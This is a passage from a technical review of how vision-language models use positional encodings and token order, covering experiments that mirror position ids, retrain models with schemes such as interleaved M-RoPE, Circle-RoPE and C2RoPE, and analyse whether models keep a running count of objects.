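or 45 degrees for $M = 1$ but only 1.1 degrees for $M = 50$. The next layer normalises the sum and so receives little more than the original direction. Anything an early layer writes into a long image token stays faint, including what the token has picked up from earlier tokens.

This version of the argument is at least consistent with the architecture. It predicts that image tokens exchange little information in the first layers, not that words are insensitive to the positions of image tokens. It would also make a running count harder to build, because each object's token has to get the count so far from earlier tokens. This difficulty would end once later layers add vectors long enough to have a meaningful effect.

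### Retraining with shorter image vectors

To test their explanation, the researchers retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B on its original data with image vectors scaled to the length of text vectors. In another version, they also gave the language model features from the encoder's middle layers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. VQAv2 and GQA contain general questions about photographs, and POPE asks whether certain objects are present.

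| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Scaled vectors | Scaled vectors and middle-layer features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic benchmark | 56.63 | 59.30 | 64.80 |
| CV-Bench, two-dimensional part | 56.59 | 59.91 | 58.69 |
| VQAv2 | 78.20 | 78.76 | 79.17 |
| GQA | 61.46 | 62.04 | 62.52 |
| POPE | 87.30 | 87.30 | 87.70 |

Scaling alone accounts for 2.67 of the 8.17 points gained on the synthetic benchmark. The other 5.5 points came with the middle-layer features, which put more location information into the tokens, so this part of the gain doesn't show whether the language model uses their order. The researchers suspect that these features make the language model less likely to develop its own sensitivity to position.

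The gains from scaling are also uneven. When questions identified objects by colour, accuracy rose by 8.4 points for absolute positions and 5.4 for relative ones, but accuracy on the relative positions of objects identified by shape fell by 1.6 points. On the synthetic questions, the researchers' measure of how widely attention spreads over the image, its normalised entropy, rose from 0.76 to 0.90 with scaling, even though they describe the original model's attention as scattered and the scaled version's as focused.

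They report that their changes restore sensitivity to position. Better answers alone wouldn't show this, since a language model trained on text may learn more easily from image vectors that are similar in length to text vectors. Shuffling the image tokens in the retrained models would be more informative. If scaling makes the language model rely on order, shuffling should reduce the scaled version's accuracy more than the original's.

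### Editing ids and order separately

Shuffling image tokens changes both their order and their position ids, so Cui and colleagues changed each one separately. In their id-only edit, every token stays in place but gets the position id of the mirrored column. In the order-only edit, every token moves to the mirrored place but keeps its own id.

The order-only edit changes only which image tokens can attend to which others, so any effect on the answer must pass through the image tokens' states. A question word after the image can attend to all the image tokens in any order. In the first layer, it computes the same weighted sum as before, because the tokens' contents and position ids are unchanged and the order of the terms doesn't affect the sum.

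Neither edit had much effect on left–right answers when the encoder's position code was intact. The table gives the share of all 383 such answers on CV-Bench that changed.

| Edit in the language model | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Order only, columns mirrored | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| Order only, rows mirrored | 3.7% | 4.4% |
| Order only, column by column | 3.1% | 3.9% |
| Ids only, columns mirrored | 0.8% | 0.3% |
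| Order and ids, columns mirrored | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Mirroring the columns of image tokens changed no more left–right answers than mirroring the rows, which should not affect left and right. The column result alone is weak evidence about whether the model uses token order, because a column mirror leaves most pairs of tokens in the same order. But the row mirror reverses the order of every pair in different rows, and left–right answers survived that too.

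The order-only result was similar in the other two series. On questions the model answered correctly for both the original and the flipped photograph, the column mirror changed 2.0 percent of left–right answers in InternVL3-2B and 0.3 percent in Qwen3-VL-4B. On the What'sUp photographs, it changed none of Qwen3-VL-4B's 203 answers.

When the encoder's position code was intact, the id-only edit changed at most 2.8 percent of such answers in every model and setting Cui and colleagues tried. This is weak evidence about Qwen2.5-VL, because its width ids control such slow rotations that the answers would probably stay the same even if the language model relied on those ids. The edit changes the rotations far more in InternVL3-2B, which applies all its frequencies to a single id, but only 2.5 percent of its answers changed. In Qwen3-VL-4B, whose interleaved frequencies should also make the width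 ids matter more, 2.0 percent of answers changed on CV-Bench and 1.5 percent on What'sUp.

Semantic shortcuts don't easily explain these results. What'sUp contains the same pairs of objects in different arrangements, so general knowledge helps little in telling left from right. The contrast with LLaVA's losses on synthetic images may instead come from differences in the model, the task or the type of edit. As Cui and colleagues point out, randomly shuffling all tokens is more disruptive than mirroring one axis.

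### What the ids might do instead

Position ids could still affect how well a model uses different parts of an image. *From Bias to Balance* (2025) argues that RoPE makes a word's attention to each image token depend on the distance between them in the sequence, so some regions contribute less than others. Its remedy, Balanced Position Assignment, gives all image tokens the same position id. On the paper's own test set, this markedly raised accuracy and made it more even across the image, without retraining.

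Giving all image tokens the same position id removes the rotation between any two of them, as the proof by Liu, Zhang and colleagues implies. Those models can become more accurate after this change, which suggests that they get most of the layout from something other than these ids. The improvement also shows that the ids had been affecting the answers, so they can matter even when mirroring leaves a left–right answer unchanged.

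*IVC-Prune*, a method for discarding image tokens, provides opposing evidence. Cui and colleagues summarise it as showing that the language model's rotary positions serve as implicit coordinates, and that removing the tokens that anchor them makes models worse at locating objects. They suggest that both findings can be true if the position ids help the model select or locate tokens without determining the direction it reports. The mirror tests can't confirm this because they mainly measure which relation the model chooses.

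### Where language-side edits change answers

Answers about above and below are less stable. Reversing the order of the rows while keeping each token's id changed 16.9 percent of all up–down answers in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 18.7 percent in the 7B version. To test whether the models were following the reversed order, Cui and colleagues compared this edit with other rearrangements on the questions that the models answer correctly both before and after a real vertical flip.

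| Order-only edit | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rows mirrored | 23.9% | 20.8% |
| Rows shifted by half the height | 15.9% | 11.6% |
| Rows shuffled at random | 12.5% | 11.2% |

The row mirror has the largest effect, but not clearly larger than both of the others. In the 3B model, only about half of the up–down answers that changed under the row mirror also changed when the photograph was turned upside down. This fits the explanation that the mirror disrupts the model better than the explanation that the model reads direction from row order. The share was 80 percent in the 7B model, so it is more plausible that row order contributes there. Up–down answers may also be easier to disturb in general, since they depend less on the image than left–right answers do.

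Mirroring the height ids alone changed 9.1 percent of these answers in the 3B model and 12.1 percent in the 7B model. Height ids control faster rotations than width ids in Qwen2.5-VL, so it is not surprising that they have a larger effect. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the same edit changed 1.0 percent.

Another exception appears when the encoder no longer supplies column positions. After Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's width code, left–right accuracy fell to about 50 percent, and each model answered few questions correctly for both the original and the flipped photograph. On those questions, mirroring the language model's position ids and token order together changed 29.8 percent of the answers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 29.5 percent in InternVL3-2B. Mirroring the ids alone changed 20.5 percent in InternVL3-2B, so that model's answers still depend on them despite its training with variable steps.

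These figures come from only 47 and 44 questions, and many of the answers may have been lucky guesses. A model that guessed separately for each photograph would get both versions right a quarter of the time, which is about 96 of the 383 questions and twice as many as qualified. Any disturbance might change such weakly supported answers. The result is compatible with a weak contribution from the language model, like the backup that Cui, Prakash and colleagues found with coloured squares, but on these photographs it wasn't enough to raise accuracy above chance.

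The best evidence that the language model can use token order to tell left from right comes from images split into pieces. Cui and colleagues cut photographs into a left and a right tile and had InternVL3-2B encode each one separately. Both tiles then have the same position codes, so a token's code doesn't show which tile it came from. The main remaining clue is the order of the tokens in the sequence, although the image contents along the cut could also help.

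Left–right accuracy was 73.1 percent with a single tile, 66.7 percent with two tiles in the normal order and 63.0 percent with the two tiles swapped. These percentages are consistent with a set of 108 questions, in which case the swap would have reduced the number of correct answers by only four. The effect is clearer in the model's confidence. Swapping the tiles lowered the log-odds of the correct answer by an average of 0.64 (95 percent interval 0.40 to 0.90), which roughly halved the odds.

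The model still makes limited use of the tile order. If it relied fully on that order, swapping the tiles would reverse its answer whenever the two objects were in different tiles. By default, the model also receives a thumbnail of the whole image, which the encoder processes in one piece. With this thumbnail, reversing the order of the tile columns and of the tokens within them changed only 2.8 percent of the answers.

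Video is similar, because a position code within one frame can't show which frame came first. Cui and colleagues cite a study of video models in which reversing the frames harmed the understanding of time far more than editing the position encodings did. Language models thus seem to use token order when the encoder's output doesn't already convey position or time, and to need it much less when it does.

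### Order without position ids

A language model with a causal mask still has information about token order after position ids are removed or mirrored, because later tokens can attend to more tokens than earlier tokens can. This is true even in a layer with no positional encoding.

*VectraYX-Vision-1B* (Santillana, 2026) describes a small VLM for cybersecurity screenshots whose language model uses RoPE in three of every four layers and no positional encoding in the fourth. The design relies on earlier findings that transformers with a causal mask can learn position implicitly. A version with RoPE in every layer did better on only one of nine test fields. Santillana considers the comparison inconclusive because the scores were near the floor and the altered model used weights trained for the original design.

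How could the mask alone support a running count? Suppose the image follows a single start marker, and each image token attends equally to the marker and to every image token up to itself. The token at place $k$ then averages over $k + 2$ tokens. Let one component of the value vectors be 1 for the start marker and 0 for everything else. Let another be $o_i$, which is 1 if token $i$ contains an object and 0 if it doesn't. The token at place $k$ receives

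$$\left(\frac{1}{k+2},\ \frac{R_k}{k+2}\right),$$

where $R_k$ is the running count. Dividing the second number by the first gives $R_k$, and the small network after the attention step could learn to approximate this division.

In the 4 by 4 example, objects A, B and C are at places 3, 4 and 10. C's token receives 1/12 and 3/12, so its count is 3. Reordering the tokens column by column leaves C at place 10 but moves B to place 1 and A to place 12. C's token now receives 1/12 and 2/12, so its count is 2, and A's count becomes 3. The last token receives 1/17 and 3/17 in either order, so the total is the same.

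Nobody has found this mechanism in a VLM. It would also become imprecise in larger images, because at the end of a 16 by 16 grid one more object changes the second number by only 1/257. And it wouldn't work in Gemma 3, because image tokens there can attend to one another in both directions, so each would receive the total. But it proves that a count can depend entirely on token order without using position ids. So even if a strong edit to the position ids changed no counts, the model could still be using a running counter.

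The relation tests also leave open the possibility that a language model depends on the order of the tokens when it counts, even if it ignores that order when it answers "left". To say which of two objects is on the left, the model can compare locations that the encoder has already put into the tokens, whereas a running count needs only the order of the tokens.

The shuffle probably had little effect on LLaVA's counting accuracy too, since more than half of the questions in the two-dimensional part of CV-Bench are about counting and the model's score barely changed. But a running count could also give the correct total after a shuffle, as the example shows, so this doesn't settle the question either.

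## Training models with different positional encodings

Editing the positional signals in a trained model shows which ones it uses, but these can differ sharply from what a model can learn to use when trained with a different scheme. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested the same change by editing a trained model and by training a model with it. They gave all the image tokens of a picture identical position ids for attention among themselves, so the ids no longer indicated where patches were relative to one another.

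Giving image tokens identical position ids in the released Qwen3-VL-2B lowered its accuracy at drawing a box around a described object from 82.4 to 18.5 percent. A model trained with identical ids from the start reached 82.2 percent, and one trained with ordinary ids reached 82.5 percent.

The released model evidently depends on these ids, but a model of the same design can learn to draw roughly correct boxes without them, since it still has the encoder's position code and the order of the tokens. Editing a signal in an existing model can therefore exaggerate how much the task needs it. If a model retrained without the signal does well, the existing model may still rely on it.

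The released model's average on four benchmarks of spatial understanding fell only from 43.6 to 42.1, so drawing boxes depends on the ids far more than answering questions does. This fits the earlier finding that mirroring the language model's ids changes few left–right answers. But some of the collapse in box drawing may come from general disruption, because the model had never received a picture in which every token had the same position.

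### Position within the image and between text and image

Since no single set of ids can keep the offsets between patches and also give every patch the same offset from a word, Liu, Zhang and colleagues gave each patch $a$ two sets:

$$\mathbf{p}_a = (t,\ h_a,\ w_a), \qquad \tilde{\mathbf{p}}_a = (t,\ t,\ t)$$

The second set puts every patch of an image at the same point. Either set can be used for attention among image tokens, and either can be used for attention between text and image, which gives four versions of a model.

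They trained each version at two sizes, 2 billion and 4 billion parameters, using interleaved frequencies. All versions of the same size started from the same weights, which combined Qwen3-VL's encoder, a Qwen3 language model trained only on text, and an untrained connecting network. The first stage trained this network on 558,000 samples. The second trained the whole model on 779,000 samples, plus extra examples of box drawing.

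The table shows averages over three runs. A strict box overlaps the correct one by at least 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. The spatial score is the average across the four benchmarks.

| Positions that the ids encode | Strict boxes, 2B | Strict boxes, 4B | Spatial score, 2B | Spatial score, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds | 19.3% | 28.0% | 34.9 | 38.0 |
| Only among image tokens | 20.5% | 29.2% | 36.1 | 39.3 |
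| Only between text and image | 18.6% | 23.9% | 34.6 | 38.8 |
| Neither | 18.9% | 26.2% | 35.4 | 38.3 |

Removing position among image tokens lowered the 4B model's score at the strict box threshold by 4.1 points, far more than the variation between runs. The 2B model's score fell by 0.7 points, which could be chance. At a looser threshold of 0.5, all four versions of each model size scored within a point of each other. The position ids therefore help mainly with placing box edges exactly, at least in the larger model.

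Removing the positional offsets between text and image raised the strict score by 1.2 points at both model sizes and the spatial score by about as much. Average scores on ten general benchmarks barely changed. In the released models, the same removal changed average scores by at most 0.4 points. Liu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that these offsets add little as a spatial reference and can do harm during training. The harm is small under this scheme, and they caution that it may not carry over to the much longer training of commercial models.

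The gain was larger in two schemes designed for video. Removing the text–image offsets raised the strict score by 2.8 points (2B) and 1.4 points (4B) with VideoRoPE, and by 9.1 and 7.3 points with HoPE, a related scheme. These results come from single runs, and both schemes have a flaw that could explain part of the gain.

### Comparing layouts and frequencies

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multimodal Positional Encoding in Vision–Language Models*, identified this flaw when they compared seven positional schemes. They joined Qwen2.5-VL's encoder to a text model, Qwen2.5-7B, froze the encoder, and trained the rest on about 2 million samples. Only the positional scheme differed between runs, each of which took about 512 hours of computing on Nvidia A100 chips.

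The paper proposes three guidelines: position ids should be unambiguous and preserve the image's layout, every axis should have both fast and slow frequencies, and text should keep exactly the encoding the language model was trained on. Two of the seven schemes follow all three. One is the interleaved scheme that the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* credits to this paper. The other, multi-head RoPE, gives each axis its own attention heads, so each axis can use the full range of frequencies.

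| Scheme | Ten image benchmarks | ChartQA (questions about charts) | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional RoPE | 65.69 | 56.84 | 73.48 |
| M-RoPE | 65.18 | 63.56 | 73.69 |
| VideoRoPE | 60.64 | 54.88 | 72.59 |
| Circle-RoPE | 62.86 | 53.72 | 74.96 |
| Multi-head RoPE | 66.40 | 62.44 | 74.92 |
| Interleaved M-RoPE | 66.65 | 62.12 | 75.85 |

One-dimensional RoPE does not give image tokens row or column ids, but it does about as well as M-RoPE in two of the table's three columns, the exception being charts.

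Interleaved M-RoPE differs from M-RoPE in two ways. It mixes the frequencies, and it restarts the row and column ids at zero for each image, which Huang and colleagues call spatial-reset. They trained another version with mixed frequencies but no restart, which scored 65.87 on images and 74.40 on boxes. Mixing the frequencies added about 0.7 points to each score, and restarting the ids added another 0.8 on images and 1.5 on boxes.

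The first gain is surprisingly small. Interleaving makes the fastest width pair rotate thousands of times farther per column, so box accuracy should have improved much more if the language model had relied on its width ids to place objects horizontally. The model probably gets most of its information about horizontal position from the encoder.

The second gain can't come from a better layout within the image. The restart changes a patch's ids from $(t,\ t+h,\ t+w)$ to $(t,\ h,\ w)$, but the offset between two patches of the same image stays $(0,\ h_b-h_a,\ w_b-w_a)$. Only the offsets to text and to other images change. The gain may come from the model using the image more. In a test on documents, the share of attention going to image tokens rose from 16 to 28 percent in layer 20 and from 12 to 23 percent in layer 28, though it fell slightly in layer 12.

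Huang and colleagues also varied how many of the 64 frequency pairs each axis gets.

| Pairs for time, height and width | Ten image benchmarks | Boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 24, 20, 20 | 66.65 | 75.85 |
| 32, 16, 16 | 64.07 | 74.65 |
| 48, 8, 8 | 65.06 | 72.87 |

Box accuracy falls steadily as the spatial axes lose pairs. The image score falls and then partly recovers, which suggests that differences of about a point can be due to chance. The researchers report one run per setting, so the small gains above may also be due to chance.

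Faster rotation on the spatial axes didn't help either. Lowering their base from 1,000,000 to 10,000 reduced the image score from 66.65 to 60.15. Text tokens also have position ids on those axes, so the change altered the encoding of text. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to the resulting mismatch with the language model's earlier training.

VideoRoPE and HoPE are flawed because their image ids can overlap with those of the text that follows. Both centre an image's row and column ids on the line of text positions, and in a large image these ids extend into the range that the answer will use. VideoRoPE's accuracy on DocVQA, a set of questions about documents, was 60.1 percent, compared with 81.5 percent for M-RoPE. Models with this layout sometimes produced endless strings such as "1111…", even when Huang and colleagues applied the layout only after training. Liu, Zhang and colleagues'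 neutral ids would remove both the overlap and the differences between patches, so the large gains with HoPE don't show which of the two had hurt performance.

### Circle-RoPE

Circle-RoPE tries to make every patch equally distant from a given word while keeping the patches distinct from each other. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Circle-RoPE*, measure the problem as the average variation in distance. For $N$ image tokens $i$ and $T$ text tokens $x$, with $d(x,i)$ the distance between their ids and $\bar{d}_x$ its average over the image, the measure is

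$$\text{PTD} = \frac{1}{NT}\sum_x\sum_i \left|d(x,i) - \bar{d}_x\right|.$$

In an example with nine image tokens and five text tokens, it is 2.22 for one-dimensional ids, 0.64 for M-RoPE and 0 for Circle-RoPE.

The position ids of text tokens lie on the line $(m, m, m)$. Circle-RoPE places the image tokens on a ring around this line, in a plane perpendicular to it. A token's angle on the ring is an average of its direction from the centre of the picture and an angle given by its place in the scan, $2\pi k/N$ for token $k$ of $N$.

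Liu, Zhang and colleagues point out that patches at equal distances from a word can be rotated differently, because each frequency pair turns with only one axis. Take a ring of radius 10 with patches at $(7.07, -7.07, 0)$ and $(-7.07, 7.07, 0)$, and a word at $(5, 5, 5)$. Both patches are 13.2 away from the word, but their offsets on the first axis are 2.07 and −12.07, so the pairs on that axis rotate them differently. To prove that the bias disappears, Wang, Guo and colleagues assume that a patch's expected score depends only on its total distance from the word.

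Qwen2.5-VL-3B was fine-tuned for one pass over about 1 million samples with the encoder frozen. The final version alternates between layers with the ring and layers with ordinary M-RoPE. It averaged 58.46 over five benchmarks, compared with 57.46 for the same training with M-RoPE in every layer. The largest gain was 2.58 points, on questions about diagrams. Using the ring in every layer gave 58.33, so alternating the layers added only 0.13 points.

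One control gave all image tokens the same id, which also makes every patch equally distant from a word. It scored 54.67, compared with 56.76 for M-RoPE and 57.76 for Circle-RoPE, so equal distance alone was not enough to match either. But the control started from a model already trained with M-RoPE, and part of the gap may come from having to adapt. In Liu, Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which started from a text-only language model, removing both kinds of position reduced performance far less.

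Even Circle-RoPE required the model to adapt. Its training loss was higher than M-RoPE's after 3,000 steps and still slightly higher after 8,463, although by then its score on a mathematics benchmark had moved 0.39 points ahead.

Huang and colleagues did not find this gain consistently. Circle-RoPE scored 2.3 points below M-RoPE on images and 1.3 points above it on boxes. They trained from a text-only language model and may not have alternated the layers, so the two results don't strictly conflict.

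### C2RoPE and its causal mask

*C2RoPE* (Ye, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) changes both the position ids and the attention mask. It was designed for LLaVA-3D, a model that answers questions about rooms from 16 views. Each image token keeps its one-dimensional position $m$ and also gets coordinates $x$ and $y$, measured from the centre of the image. Of the 128 channels in an attention head, the 96 fastest-rotating encode $m$, and the last 32 alternate between $x$ and $y$. Scan order therefore remains the dominant signal in the ids.

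In the causal mask, C2RoPE replaces scan order with an order based on the Chebyshev distance from the centre,

$$D = \max(|x|,\ |y|),$$

which groups the tokens into square rings. In the 4 by 4 example, the four middle cells form one ring and the twelve outer cells another. Object C is in the inner ring, and A and B are in the outer one.

This change matters for a running count because the mask determines which objects a token can attend to. The next table shows how many objects are accessible at each object, including itself, if tokens can attend to their own ring and all earlier rings.

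| Mask | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary causal mask | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rings, outer ring first | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Rings, inner ring first | 3 | 3 | 1 |

With either ring order, the mask alone can no longer give A a count of 1 and B a count of 2. A model trained this way would have to count ring by ring, use the ids to recover the scan order, or form the total later. Reading the latent counts in such a model would be a good test of how much a running count depends on the mask, but Ye and colleagues tested only the models' answers.

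ScanQA and SQA3D are collections of questions about indoor scenes. Exact-match accuracy rose from 27.0 to 31.3 percent on ScanQA, from 55.6 to 56.8 percent on the SQA3D test set, and from 51.5 to 51.6 percent on the SQA3D validation set. Ye and colleagues used 32 selected scenes, and it isn't clear that every baseline figure in the main comparison comes from those scenes. They also didn't train a version with only the new ids or only the new mask, so the gains can't be attributed to either.

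### What the papers report about counting

None of these four papers gives a separate score for counting. Some of their benchmarks contain counting questions, including SEED-Bench and BLINK, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues use, but the papers report only overall scores. The closest result is Liu, Zhang and colleagues' attention map for the question "How many traffic lights are green?" Attention was more concentrated on the relevant regions without the text–image offsets, but they don't use the example to measure whether the count improved.

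*RVLM* (2026) directly compares two ways of encoding position in a model whose image tokens stand for whole regions instead of square patches. One version used interleaved M-RoPE and placed each token at the centre of its region. The other used one-dimensional RoPE and added a position vector calculated from the region's outline.

| Paper | Change in encoding | Base model | Training | Counting result |
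|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zhang and colleagues | Separate ids for image–image and text–image attention | Qwen3-VL design, 2B and 4B | About 1.3 million samples, plus box examples | None |
| Huang and colleagues | Seven schemes | Qwen2.5-VL encoder with Qwen2.5-7B | About 2 million samples | None |
| Wang, Guo and colleagues | Image ids on a ring | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | About 1 million samples | None |
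| Ye and colleagues | Added coordinates and a ring-based mask | LLaVA-3D-7B | Two stages | None |
| *RVLM* | M-RoPE or one-dimensional RoPE with a position vector | 1.7B language model | Two stages | Schemes within 0.3 points |

The two RVLM versions were also within 0.3 points of each other on captioning and pointing. Both give the language model each region's location, so the result suggests that the form of this information matters little for counting, but it doesn't show that a model can count without location information. Region tokens also change the task, because an object that covers many patches may need only one token.

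### From a higher score to a mechanism

Suppose a new encoding raised counting accuracy by five points. We could attribute the gain to the model keeping better track of objects along the scan only if the encoding had improved that tracking and changed nothing else that affects the answer.

The training experiments give several reasons to doubt this. Restarting the ids increased attention to the image, which could improve counting whatever method the model uses. Removing the overlap between image and text ids would prevent answers such as "1111…", which are scored as wrong even if the model's internal count is correct. Sharper boundaries between neighbouring objects would help both a model that keeps a running count and one that adds everything up at the end.

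Retraining also lets other parts of the model compensate. Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained the encoder in their second stage, so it may have learned to put more location information into the tokens when the language model's ids supplied less. That would help explain why the model could still draw boxes. Huang and colleagues kept the encoder frozen, so it could not adapt, but the connecting network and the language model still could. Wang, Guo and colleagues froze both the encoder and the connecting network in their main experiments, so only the language model could adapt.

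Some networks can recover a missing positional signal without retraining. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) describes an experiment on image encoders in which researchers switched off the rotations in the early layers and restored them in the later ones. The later layers rebuilt much of the lost spatial structure. So if a model's score doesn't change when a positional signal is removed, the model may still be using position.

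Circle-RoPE shows that very different positional encodings can produce nearly the same benchmark scores. Wang, Guo and colleagues varied the mixture of angles on the ring from pure scan order to pure direction from the centre. Pure scan order puts the first and last image tokens next to each other on the ring, while pure direction gives the same position to tokens on the same ray from the centre. Yet with a radius of 10, the average over three benchmarks stayed between 47.77 and 47.98 across the mixtures. The layers with ordinary M-RoPE, which these versions probably kept, may have supplied the missing layout information.

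Researchers could learn more about counting from a training experiment if they also edited the resulting models. The small Go-board model of Pang and colleagues would be a practical place to start. It has a two-layer encoder and 32-component vectors, and it uses M-RoPE. Researchers could retrain it separately with one-dimensional RoPE, with no position ids, and with a ring-based mask, then reorder the image tokens in each version and read the count at every stone. If all versions gave equally accurate totals but only some had counts that followed the token order, the running count would be one learned solution among several.
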